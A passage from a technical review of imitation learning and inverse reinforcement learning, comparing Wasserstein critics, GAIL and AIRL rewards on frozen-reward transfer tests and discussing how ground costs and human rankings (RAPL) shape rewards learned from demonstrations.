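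In both economic cases, the people being studied produced the coupling, and there is a theory of why it should be optimal. The shopper wants value for money, and two people in the matching market who would gain by pairing up can do so. Migration is a weaker case, because nobody assigns Europeans to countries at the least total cost. In imitation, the demonstrator supplies only one of the two distributions, so B never decided which of the learner's steps should move to position 4.

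A Wasserstein-1 potential still has an economic meaning that fits the critic well. Fahli and Galichon interpret the potential as the price of a good at each location, where prices can't differ by more than the cost of shipping. In this analogy, the learner's time is the supply and the demonstrator's time is the demand. When the learner moved from 0 to 4, the excess supply moved with it, so B's critic reversed. A price can fall when supply arrives even if the buyers' tastes haven't changed, so it would be a mistake to read the price as their taste.

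Differences in the potential measure how much the Wasserstein distance would fall if the learner shifted a little of its time from one state to another. If they reflect anyone's goals, they reflect those of whoever chose the training objective. The demonstrator need not care about that distance or know that a learner exists.

### Demonstrators who would meet the condition

Some demonstrators do solve transport problems. A taxi dispatcher produces a coupling when she assigns drivers to passengers, and inverse optimal transport could estimate from it how she trades off waiting time against fuel, up to terms that depend only on the driver or only on the passenger. A program that imitates her by reducing a Wasserstein distance would compute a second coupling, between its dispatches and hers, and its critic would come from that coupling rather than the one that reflects her priorities.

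The shopper's case can be carried over more directly. Lanier and colleagues allow a "bundle" to be any list of numbers that can be given a price, including a list of choice probabilities. An occupancy measure is also a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and the price could be a toll on the time spent in each. The theorem would apply to a demonstrator who performed under several known tolls and disliked each additional unit of toll equally, but none of the imitation methods described so far collects such data.

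Ordinary demonstrations correspond to a single price list. Reshuffling behaviours among periods with identical tolls never changes the total bill, so every demonstrator passes the money-pump test, however erratic their behaviour. The only restriction on utility is that no achievable behaviour has higher utility than the observed one, and a utility of zero everywhere satisfies that. The economists' theorem therefore adds little when applied to a normal imitation dataset, because its conditions hold trivially.

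Tolls would make the test informative. Suppose B spends 50% of the first period at position 4 with no toll, and in the second period pays a toll of 1 per unit of time at 4 and nothing at 0. If B raises its share of time at 4 to 70% in the second period, it pays 0.7 in tolls. It would have paid only 0.5 if it had spent 70% of the first period at 4 and 50% of the second, so no utility function of this kind explains its choices. If B lowers its share to 30%, its choices are consistent with such a function, and the 50% split is worth between 0 and 0.2 more to it than the 30% split.

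The second response would also show that no sum of rewards over positions can reproduce B's utility, a question the untolled recording left open. A demonstrator maximising such a sum, if indifferent between 0 and 4 without the toll, should abandon 4 completely once any toll applies there. If B still spends 30% of its time at 4, it either values dividing its time or chooses with some randomness, as the entropy-maximising demonstrator does. In either case, its utility depends on its whole pattern of behaviour.

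If a demonstrator switches among a finite number of behaviours under enough different tolls, the result for discrete choices would determine the utility differences between those behaviours. It wouldn't determine the reward at each step, because shaping only adds the same constant to each of those utilities, and the potential is determined only up to a constant. Varying the tolls therefore can't replace observing demonstrators with different transition laws or different patience.

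## Whether the learned reward lasts: later learners, fresh learners and new dynamics

A shopper's utility function still explains her purchases after the shop changes its prices. Researchers often make a similar claim when they say that a learned reward "transfers", but they use the word to mean at least three different things.

The claim that a learned reward lasts sometimes means that the reward is stable, so a given state keeps the same reward as the learner continues training. It can also mean that the reward passes the frozen-reward test by training a new policy well, in the original environment or a changed one. Sometimes it means only that the method still works in a new setting if it starts again there with the old demonstrations and computes a new reward. Recomputing can be very useful, but it tests the method rather than the reward function, because the old function is not used.

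Most of the relevant experiments use GAIL-style classifiers, not Wasserstein critics. Some of the problems in these experiments apply to both, but others come from a fault that Wasserstein critics don't have.

### How far the reward drifts during training

The cleanest measurement of drift comes from Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy on the task's true reward and kept samples of its behaviour from every stage between its first attempts and competent running. They then scored every sample with every saved discriminator. Because the samples stayed the same, any change in their scores came from the discriminator.

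The early discriminators could distinguish clumsy behaviour from the demonstrator's. The late ones were better at distinguishing skilled behaviour from the demonstrator's, but they no longer detected clumsy behaviour and gave the worst samples higher rewards than the best ones.

Luo, Cao and Yu attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from old examples when they train on new ones. The final discriminator had been training against a skilled learner for a long time, and its recent data contained no examples of a beginner's behavior.

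Once imitation succeeds, any useful shape in a Wasserstein critic also comes from earlier training rounds. If critics forget as discriminators do, they may lose that shape too.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured reward drift in adversarial motion priors, a popular way of teaching simulated characters to move like people in motion-capture recordings. The discriminator in this method classifies pairs of successive states by whether they came from the recordings. Diwan and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk, froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. They then plotted the frozen policy's rewards over several rollouts.

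The rewards varied widely, and their range differed greatly between the three pause points, though the spread was smaller when the policy had trained for longer. This is weaker evidence than the HalfCheetah test because the rollouts themselves differ, so some of the spread may come from differences in motion. It also covers only early training, since the full walking runs used 60 million samples.

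In a separate test, Diwan and colleagues paused the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 iterations the discriminator separated the policy's motions from the recordings perfectly. Its slope and its outputs on the policy's motions quickly fell to zero. How low a policy's reward is can therefore depend on how long the discriminator has trained since the policy last changed.

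This second result carries over poorly to Wasserstein critics, which were meant to solve this problem. An exact Wasserstein critic slopes from one distribution to the other even when a classifier could separate the two perfectly and be flat on both.

### A reward fitted before the learner exists

Diwan and colleagues' remedy is to fit the reward to the recordings before any learner has trained. They add different amounts of noise to the recorded motions and train a network whose slope points from the noisy versions back towards the originals. The network's output, which they call an energy, is high near the recordings and falls with distance from them. The energy can't drift, because it is fitted without using the learner's behaviour.

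The algorithm has 50 fixed versions of the energy, from very blurred to very sharp, but the learner's progress determines which one is in use and how large its rewards are. The algorithm moves to a sharper version when the learner's return rises enough and goes back when the return drops. It also subtracts the learner's recent average return before passing the reward through a squashing function.

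A stable reward gave little advantage in imitation. The average pose error for walking was 0.51 metres with both the new method and adversarial motion priors. The new method was slightly better at running, with an error of 0.62 metres against 0.65, but adversarial motion priors had the lower error on the other four motions. The new method matched the smoothness of the recordings more closely on most motions. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods do so well despite their problems.

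Stability is also weak evidence that the energy encodes a preference. The energy measures how closely a motion resembles the recordings, and it would do so just as reliably if the person recorded had been limping because of an injury.

### Flow-matched motion priors

A method from September 2026 is closer to the Wasserstein critic. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk using a potential from entropy-regularised transport. Their score for a short stretch of motion $x$ is

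$$S(x)=A_E(x)-\tfrac12\big[A_{P,1}(x)+A_{P,2}(x)\big].$$

The first term comes from transporting the learner's current motions onto the demonstrator's. The two subtracted terms come from transporting the learner's motions onto themselves, which corrects a bias that the entropy introduces. The learner's current behaviour therefore affects all three terms. The score changes even when a different sample of motions is drawn from the same policy, so Zou and colleagues average over many samples.

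After every rollout of 32,768 steps, they refit a neural network to this score with 128 updates. The reward is then

$$r(x)=2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{S(x)-m}{q}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $m$ and $q$ are the median and interquartile range of the scores in the current rollout. The network stays fixed for one round of policy improvement, and then the process repeats.

Zou and colleagues describe their aim as learning "a scalar preference over realized motion", but the rescaling alone makes a motion's reward depend on how it compares with the learner's other motions. A motion with the median score earns 1, and one that scores an interquartile range higher earns about 1.46. If the learner improves until that better motion is its new median, the motion's reward falls to 1, even if $S$ hasn't changed.

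The test measured how well the network predicts the transport score for motions outside the rollout it was fitted to. The network trained on a robot that stood still. One version learned only from the score's values at the learner's motions. Another also learned from the score's slope at those motions, and the full method added slopes along the routes from the learner's motions to the demonstrator's. The last two columns of the table come from separate training runs in which the robot had to learn to walk from a fixed standing pose.

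| Version | Error on unseen standing motions | Correlation at the demonstrator's motions | Correlation on real walking | Walking speed (m/s) | Falls in 1,024 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 0.094 | 0.826 | 0.618 | 0.047 | 315 |
| Values and slopes | 0.069 | 0.157 | 0.463 | 0.147 | 243 |
| Full method | 0.059 | 0.979 | 0.898 | 0.338 | 129 |

All three versions do reasonably well near the data they were fitted to, but they differ much more at the demonstrator's end of the route. A reward that looks accurate wherever the current learner goes can still be badly wrong where the learner is supposed to end up.

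However, the test doesn't measure drift, because the reference scores for the walking motions still use the standing robot as the learner. The correlation of 0.898 means that the network can predict those scores, but it doesn't show how much the score of the same walking motion would change once the learner could walk. Zou and colleagues also used one random seed, one short clip of recorded walking and no real robot.

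One control used the transport score directly, averaged over 16 samples, without the network. Starting from the fixed pose, the robot in this control drifted backwards at about 0.02 metres per second. The network's approximation of the score was more useful for training than the score itself, as is also the case with critics used to train image generators.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

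The frozen-reward test became a standard experiment with Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, trains a discriminator like GAIL's but fixes its form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. The program plugs in $\pi$ directly, so it only has to learn $f$.

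When the learner matches the demonstrator, the best $D$ is $1/2$ everywhere, as in GAIL. But $D=1/2$ requires $e^f=\pi$, so $f$ must equal $\log\pi$. It doesn't go flat along with $D$ because it has to cancel the policy in the formula for $D$. A Wasserstein critic's objective has no policy term for the critic to cancel, so nothing in it preserves the critic's shape once the distributions match.

$\log\pi$ is still a poor reward to take elsewhere, because it just rewards the demonstrator's usual action in each state, whatever that action now leads to. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

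$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The terms with $h$ can absorb any shaping, and $g$, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and all the states are linked, then $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them.

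The example with the kitchen, the study and the red and blue buttons shows why this helps. The shaped table that misled a learner after the rewiring gave different rewards for pressing red and blue in the same room, which a reward that depends only on the room can't do.

A Wasserstein critic could use part of this design. Suppose the critic takes only the state as input, and training reaches a saddle point of the game with the entropy term, where the demonstrator is soft-optimal for the critic. Suppose also that the demonstrator has the same entropy bonus as the learner, and that the true reward depends only on the state and satisfies the slope limit. Then the demonstrator's policy is soft-optimal for both the critic and the true reward, so the two can differ only by shaping. In a deterministic, linked environment, restricting the critic to states removes the shaping too. This is the best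 case for a transferable critic, but ordinary training may never reach the saddle point. The argument doesn't cover Xiao and colleagues' critic, which also takes the action as input.

Random transitions weaken the guarantee. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter condition than linking: $\mathbf{P}-I$ should have rank $|\mathcal S|-1$, where $\mathbf{P}$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. This isn't sufficient, because the first of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state environments, where actions have no effect, satisfies both conditions but provides no information about a reward on states.

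### The disabled ant and the moved wall

Fu and colleagues first tested small random problems with 16 states and four actions, where they could compare the learned reward directly with the true one. The state-only version recovered the true reward. They then learned rewards in one environment and trained new policies on them in another. In one test, a four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs and needed a new gait. In the other, a wall in a small maze moved, so the way to the goal was round the other side. They reported that state-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

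In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests with five random seeds each. They compared two forms of AIRL with their own variational method, which adds a term for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. The table also shows how well each method's own learner imitated a demonstrator on a standard ant. Higher scores are better throughout.

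| Reward | Imitation, standard ant | Frozen reward, disabled ant | Frozen reward, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 935 | 433 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 271 | 176 | −8.1 |
| AIRL, state and action | 646 | 46 | −19.3 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | 641 | 348 | −7.0 |

The version of AIRL that takes actions as input produced a much better imitator than the other version, but a much worse reward. Papers on Wasserstein imitation usually compare methods by imitation score, and choosing a reward that way would have selected the wrong one here.

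Qureshi and colleagues say the state-only version falls short because it can't take actions into account. The true reward penalises violent movements, and without that penalty the ant moves too aggressively and sometimes flips over. Their own reward takes actions as input and reaches about 80% of the true reward's score on the disabled ant. Some of that score may come from empowerment, which the designers added, rather than from the demonstrations.

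Other groups had mixed results:

- *Ant, partial success.* *f-IRL* (2020) reports that a policy trained on its frozen reward learned to crawl, using the two dead legs as supports. Its AIRL runs didn't match the published performance, so it quotes the original figures instead.
- *Ant, failure.* In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learned reward failed to retrain the altered ant. The maze test worked, but with high variance.

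The crawling ant is probably the most persuasive result in this literature. No demonstration contained that gait, so the reward can't have worked just by making the new policy copy the old one. But the goal was simply to move forward, and a reward could pass this test by tracking only the speed of the ant's body.

In some transfer comparisons, a low GAIL score means that a copied policy failed, because nobody trained a new policy on GAIL's frozen discriminator. *OPIRL* (2021) retrains a policy on its own learned reward, but for imitation methods such as GAIL it moves the finished policy into the new environment, on the grounds that these methods don't explicitly recover a reward. *f-IRL* likewise quotes a GAIL result for policy transfer.

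### Good imitators, bad rewards

Luo, Cao and Yu trained GAIL on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, using eight demonstrations for each, and its learners scored between 97% and 108% of the demonstrator's return. They then froze the final discriminator and used it to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. The new policy did not reach the demonstrator's level on any of the four tasks.

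So the reward that had just guided one learner to expert performance couldn't guide another, although the task, the body and the physics were unchanged. Shaping can't explain this failure, because the environment didn't change. The likely cause is the forgetting measured on HalfCheetah, since a new policy is clumsy at first and the final discriminator no longer scores clumsy behaviour correctly. The experiment is a counterexample to an assumption that Zhang, Liu and colleagues make at one point, that a good policy guarantees a good reward.

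For changed dynamics, Luo, Cao and Yu drew 20 values of gravity, from about half to nearly twice the Earth's, and picked one at random for each trajectory. They measured what they call reward consistency. As a policy trains on the learned reward $\hat r$, its returns under $\hat r$ and under the true reward $r$ go up or down at each update. Consistency is the share of updates at which both move in the same direction:

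$$\mathrm{RC}(\hat r)=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{t=1}^{B-1}\mathbf 1\Big\{\big[J^{\hat r}(\pi_t)-J^{\hat r}(\pi_{t+1})\big]\big[J^{r}(\pi_t)-J^{r}(\pi_{t+1})\big]>0\Big\}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of policies compared, and a reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

| Learned reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, trained on all past behaviour | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
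| GAIL, with limited information about its input | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Luo, Cao and Yu | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Several figures, including GAIL's on Ant, are well below 0.5, which means the true return tended to fall when the learned return rose. Each reward was scored on the policies it had trained, so the rows don't compare the same behaviour. But the learning curves agree with the figures, and only the last method's policies came close to those trained on the true reward.

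That method makes two changes to GAIL. It averages the rewards from 100 discriminators saved throughout training, so that the reward still includes early discriminators, which can score unskilled policies. It also passes the state and the action through separate encoders, trained to discard information that would help predict the next state. Without that information, a shaped reward is harder to learn. With both changes, new policies trained on the frozen reward reached the demonstrator's level in the original environment on every task except Hopper, where averaging alone worked better.

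The second change needs careful tuning. The best strength for the encoder penalty was more than 3,000 times greater on Ant than on Hopper, and too high a strength discards information the reward depends on. An observer who doesn't know the true reward has no obvious way to choose the strength. When the researchers changed the joints' damping as well as gravity, the averaged reward did much worse on Ant than copying the old policy.

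Both diagnoses apply to Wasserstein critics. The transport dual allows a critic to learn a shaped reward, and the critic trains against a changing learner just as a discriminator does. The success of averaging is encouraging because game theory also supports averaging critics, though for a different reason. In game theory, the average must cover the whole of training to cancel the oscillation, whereas here it helps the reward retain information about bad behaviour. *Noise-Guided Transport* retains some of the same information by training its critic against a store of the learner's past experience, although this kind of store made GAIL's reward less consistent on HalfCheetah.

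### The optimiser affects the reward

A reward can also reflect the algorithm that trained the learner. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, gives the learner a bonus for randomness, while the basic form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) doesn't. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that AIRL imitates better with SAC, and tried to explain why its rewards still transferred badly.

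Suppose the demonstrator maximises an ordinary reward $r(s)$ without any bonus, and AIRL with SAC ends up reproducing her policy $\pi^*$. The recovered reward is then

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')]-f(s)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi^*(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where $f$ is now any function of the state and $\alpha$ is the size of SAC's bonus. The middle terms are shaping. The last term is a deduction for moving to states where the demonstrator's choices vary, and it offsets the bonus that the learner would collect there. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a step that leads to an even choice between two actions loses about 0.62. If someone rebuilds the environment so that the step leads elsewhere, the deduction remains even though its reason has gone.

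Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that one should use PPO to recover the reward and SAC only afterwards, to train new policies on it. The formula supports a narrower conclusion, because the extra term comes from the learner having a bonus that the demonstrator lacks. If she had the same bonus, the term would cancel, and by the same algebra PPO would leave a term with the opposite sign. The term also vanishes if she has a single best action in every state, because $\log 1=0$. Choosing an optimiser therefore involves an assumption about the demonstrator, which someone choosing for speed makes without noticing.

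This applies to Wasserstein methods as much as to AIRL, because the size of the learner's entropy bonus also affects a saddle-point critic.

Some evidence suggests that the PPO version depends less on where it was trained. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies trained in a complicated maze performed about equally well with rewards learned in either of two other, simpler mazes. The tests also include the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice the usual length.

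### Recomputing the reward in a new body or world

Sometimes nobody needs the old reward, because the demonstrations are still available. But the learner may be unable to do what the demonstrator did, or may not even have the same states. For example, there is no natural ground cost between a person's pose and a four-legged robot's.

Gromov–Wasserstein imitation avoids that comparison by using only distances within each world. Let $d_L$ be the distance between two of the learner's states and $d_E$ the distance between two of the demonstrator's. The method looks for a coupling that matches pairs of learner states to pairs of demonstrator states that are equally far apart:

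$$\min_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{x,x'}\sum_{y,y'}\big(d_L(x,x')-d_E(y,y')\big)^2\,\Gamma(x,y)\,\Gamma(x',y').$$

Suppose demonstrator B walks in the corridor, dividing its time between positions 0 and 4, while the learner climbs a ladder. If the learner divides its time between rungs 10 and 14, its cost is zero because both pairs are four units apart, and nobody has to specify which rung corresponds to which position.

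But because of this flexibility, the method discards most of what one might want to know about B. In the corridor, a learner that divides its time between 2 and 6 also gets a perfect score, although B never goes to either place. For demonstrator A, who stays at 3, a learner that stands still anywhere gets a perfect score. The method copies the shape of the behaviour, which doesn't include A's apparent liking for position 3.

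A reward built from this cost also gives the same position different values depending on what else the learner does. If a two-step rollout stays at 0, the cost against B is 8, so each step gets a reward of −4. If the rollout visits 0 and then 4, both rewards are 0.

Indirect imitation learning deals with a learner that has the same states as the demonstrator but different dynamics, such as a robot with weaker motors. Matching the demonstrator exactly may be impossible, so the learner imitates a store of its own best trajectories instead, and only has to copy what it has already done. The method trains a Wasserstein critic to separate the demonstrator's states from those in the store, and uses the critic to decide which new trajectories to add.

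The critic here ranks attempts by how close they came to the demonstrations, and it changes whenever the store improves. If the weaker robot learns to walk, that shows that the demonstrations contain enough information to guide it and that the critic ranked its attempts usefully during training. It doesn't show whether the final critic could guide another robot, but the method doesn't depend on that.

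### The experiment that would decide the matter

A limited search found no published experiment designed to run the frozen-reward test on a Wasserstein critic or a transport reward. One may well exist, but the test isn't a standard part of the field's evaluations. Running it would take fairly little work, because most of the code and environments are available.

Some transport rewards have in effect already passed the easier test, which is to train a fresh learner in the same environment. With one demonstration and a fixed ground cost, the rule that turns a trajectory into rewards never changes, so every new training run there tests that rule as a frozen reward. Dadashi and colleagues' humanoid is one such success. Changed dynamics would be a harder test. A transport reward on joint angles would be higher when a disabled ant moved its legs like a healthy one, and it would probably be low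 for the crawling gait that *f-IRL*'s ant discovered.

An experimenter could test a Wasserstein critic by training the method several times on the same demonstrations, starting the learner from a different policy each time and saving the critic at regular intervals. The experimenter would then have every saved critic score one fixed collection of behaviour, ranging from hopeless to expert, as Luo, Cao and Yu did with discriminators. If critics from different learners rank the collection differently, they imply different preferences for the demonstrator, and there is little point in asking which one is right.

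The next step is to freeze two rewards from each run, the last critic and the average of all saved critics, and train new policies from scratch on each, first in the original environment. These policies should start from ordinary starting states rather than states in the recordings, since a critic may be reliable only near states the demonstrator visited. The experiment should fix in advance how the critic's output becomes a reward. It should also include a control that gives a constant positive reward per step, since a bonus for staying upright may explain some of the success.

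The next test should change the dynamics enough to change the best behaviour. Villin and colleagues found that imitation methods did about as well as reward learning when the transition laws in their tests were equivalent, but fell behind as the laws became more diverse. A slight change in friction would therefore be a weak test. Disabling two legs is a better choice, because copying the demonstrator's movements and reaching its destination then require different gaits.

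The most important comparison is with a reward that needs no training: the negative of the ground cost to the nearest recorded state. In the corridor, this is the sensible critic $-|x-3|$ for demonstrator A. This reward stays fixed and depends only on the recording and the designer's choice of distance. If a frozen critic trains new policies no better than this reward does, adversarial training has added no lasting information about the demonstrator. If the critic does clearly better after the ant loses its legs, whichever learner it was trained against, it has learned something about the goal that neither the ground cost nor the last learner explains.

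## What this means for learning values from behaviour

Value learning aims to learn what people want well enough for a machine to act on it in situations nobody demonstrated. The inferred reward must therefore reflect the demonstrator's intentions more accurately than imitation requires. Skalse and Abate note that a reward inferred only for imitation can be wrong about those intentions as long as it helps the learner copy the demonstrator.

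### What value learning requires of a reward

A reward that represents a demonstrator's values has to rank outcomes she never produced. A machine needs that ranking when her usual option is no longer available, or when it has options she lacked. If the machine only has to copy her behaviour, it needs only the top of the ranking.

The ranking also has to stay accurate when a capable agent optimises it. Suppose a learned reward is accurate except that it greatly overrates one outcome in a thousand. A learner that compares ten outcomes has about a 1% chance of including an overrated one, but a learner that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. The more capable learner therefore does worse with the same reward.

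Finally, the observer has to know what options the demonstrator had. Someone who eats at the only restaurant open on a Sunday may not like the food. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the reward and a more accurate model reduced them. A Wasserstein objective has no behavioural model, so its results can't be improved in this way. Skalse and Abate expect some ambiguity and some error in the behavioural model to remain in all but very narrow domains, so they study how much error an inference can tolerate.

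### When position 3 is blocked

Demonstrator A stays at position 3 in the corridor. Suppose A's true reward is 10 at position 3, 9 at position 2, and 0 everywhere else, including position 4, perhaps because a heater warms only positions 2 and 3. Someone then parks a trolley at position 3, leaving enough room to squeeze past but not to stand. A learner that had recovered A's reward would go to position 2.

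The table gives three possible critics, with a constant added to each so that its value at position 3 is 0.

| Critic | Value at 2 | Value at 4 | Value elsewhere | Learner's choice with 3 blocked | A's true reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, rescaled | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 9 |
| Its mirror image | −1 | −0.1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Minus the distance from 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 or −3 | 2 or 4 | 9 or 0 |

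All three critics satisfy the slope limit and have their highest value at 3. Without the entropy term, each therefore forms a saddle point with a learner that copies A. They fit the demonstrations equally well, so no amount of extra footage of A standing at 3 would distinguish them. A transport reward doesn't help either, because 2 and 4 are equally far from the recording.

The learner's route during training can break the tie, but for a reason unrelated to A's preference. A best-response critic against a learner at position 1 gives position 2 the lowest value that the slope limit allows, so 4 scores at least as high as 2. If the learner is at 5, 2 scores at least as high as 4. The critic recovers A's preference for the warm side only if the learner approached from the cold side.

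A less consistent demonstrator would reveal more about its preferences. Suppose A chooses among 2, 3 and 4 with an entropy bonus at temperature 1, and the choice has no later consequences. A would stand at 3 about 73% of the time, at 2 about 27%, and at 4 about once in 30,000 choices. An observer who knew the behavioural model could infer from a long enough recording that A strongly prefers 2 to 4.

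The saddle-point critic for this recording also ranks 2 above 4, but the slope limit compresses the difference. Its values are 0 at position 3, about −0.69 at 2 and −1 at 4, so a true gap of 9 between 2 and 4 becomes about 0.31. This compression can lead the learner to make the wrong choice under risk, even though it has learned the right order of the positions. Suppose it can either walk to 2 or ride a cart that stops at 3 or 4 with equal probability. A's true reward averages 5 for the cart, compared with 9 for walking. The critic's values average −0.5 for the cart, compared with −0.69 for walking, so the learner takes the cart.

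Watching A while the trolley was there would settle the original question, just as demonstrations under several transition laws narrow down a reward in general.

### The ground cost as a source of values

A designer who can't observe A again has to break the tie between 2 and 4 in some other way, in practice through the ground cost. If the designer includes temperature in the state and gives it enough weight, 2 becomes closer to 3 than 4 is, and minus the distance from 3 ranks the positions correctly. But the designer has to know in advance that warmth matters, as with the cook's clean hands.

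The ground cost can in fact produce any ranking of the positions A never visited. Choose any reward whose single highest value is at 3, and let $h(x)$ be the amount by which position $x$ falls short of that value. For two different positions, define

$$d(x,y)=h(x)+h(y),$$

as if every trip had to pass through 3. This is a proper distance, and minus the distance from 3 equals the chosen reward apart from a constant. With $h(2)=1$ and $h(4)=10$, it reproduces A's true preferences between 2, 3 and 4. If we swap the two numbers, it reverses A's preference between 2 and 4. The recording fits both distances equally well.

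Designers often choose a ground cost without thinking of it as a choice about values. Suppose someone demonstrates carrying a full cup upright across a room. A chair then blocks her path, and a robot has to either take a route one metre away from hers or tilt the cup by 30 degrees to squeeze through. If the ground cost adds metres to radians, the tilt counts as 0.52 and the detour as 1, so spilling the drink is closer to the demonstration. If it adds metres to degrees, the tilt counts as 30 and the robot takes the detour, even though the demonstration is the same.

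Zhu and colleagues call the ground cost "the main modelling degree of freedom" in these methods. They advise designers to rescale coordinates measured in different units so that none dominates, and to prefer distances that reflect the task, such as ones that include safety margins. This is sensible, but deciding how large a safety margin should be is a judgement about what matters. Leaving the decision to the software doesn't avoid that judgement, because the usual gradient penalties, as Zhu and colleagues point out, tie a critic to straight-line distance whether or not it suits the task.

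### Asking people what matters

A designer can ask people about the ground cost instead of guessing it. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), a method for robots that see through a camera. RAPL first uses human preferences to train a representation, then computes an ordinary transport reward from distances in that representation.

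A person ranks three videos, $i$, $j$ and $k$, from best to worst. The method interprets the ranking as a statement about similarity, in which $j$ is closer to the best video than $k$ is. If $D$ is the transport cost between two videos in the current representation, the model gives this answer the probability

$$\frac{e^{-D(i,j)}}{e^{-D(i,j)}+e^{-D(i,k)}}.$$

Training adjusts the representation to make the person's answers more probable. In the corridor, A could rank videos of someone at 3, 2 and 4 in that order, from best to worst. With ordinary distance, the probability of this answer is one half, because 2 and 4 are equally far from 3. Training raises this probability by adjusting the representation so that 4 is farther from 3 than 2 is. One answer therefore provides information that no amount of footage of A standing at 3 could provide.

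Tian and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Franka robot arm that had to push two objects to a goal region. The simulated person preferred the robot to push the objects together instead of one at a time, and a known reward function determined this person's answers to 150 ranking queries. The researchers used the answers to adjust only the last layer of an image network, then kept the representation fixed while the robot learned. For each attempt, they computed the transport reward against the closest of ten expert videos.

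With RAPL, the robot succeeded in about 70% of its attempts, similar to its result with the true reward. No other learned reward did better than about 10%. These included the same kind of transport reward in several other representations, one of which was trained on 500 task demonstrations to measure a video's progress towards the goal. In that representation, the reward was higher when the robot pushed one object ahead of the other, because the picture then looked more like a finished task. When Tian and colleagues removed the preference for grouping in a simpler environment, a reward based on progress did about as well as RAPL.

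The comparison shows fairly clearly that the information about grouping came from the queries. Only the representation changed, while the transport calculation stayed the same, so the expert videos alone were not enough to make the reward favour grouping. The queries identified which differences between videos mattered, and the expert videos gave the robot a good example to approach. Fewer queries gave a weaker result, with a success rate of about 45% after 25 queries.

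Tian and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward network directly on the same 150 rankings, and it failed on the robot arm. Doubling the number of rankings helped only a little. This suggests that the transport structure helps a reward learn from few rankings, but the comparison isn't quite even because RAPL's reward also used the ten expert videos.

The learned reward is still far from a full account of the person's values. Over 100 videos, its average rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59, compared with 0.38 for the directly trained network and between −0.10 and 0.19 for transport in four other representations. The researchers chose videos with true rewards spread roughly evenly from bad to good, which gave the simulated person plenty of bad behaviour to rank. Demonstrations lack such behaviour, and an experimenter who doesn't know the true reward can't select videos this way.

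Some of the preference information carried over to another body. Tian and colleagues trained a representation on videos of a short stick pushing objects and used it to reward a longer stick, which is better suited to the job. The success rate rose from about 60% to about 80%, so the reward did not just reproduce the short stick's limitations in the longer one.

### A person's preferences and other people's habits

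In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with a real robot arm and a real user. They trained a policy by imitation on 100 demonstrations per task, deliberately including several ways of doing each task. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. The policy often did otherwise, for example squeezing the bag in the middle, as some demonstrations had.

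The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task. The program trained a RAPL reward on these rankings, used it to produce 200 artificial rankings, and adjusted the policy to favour the higher-ranked behaviour. The user then judged the robot in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table shows the share of attempts that met the user's preference.

| Policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
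| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward network, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward network, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport reward, best of three other representations | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

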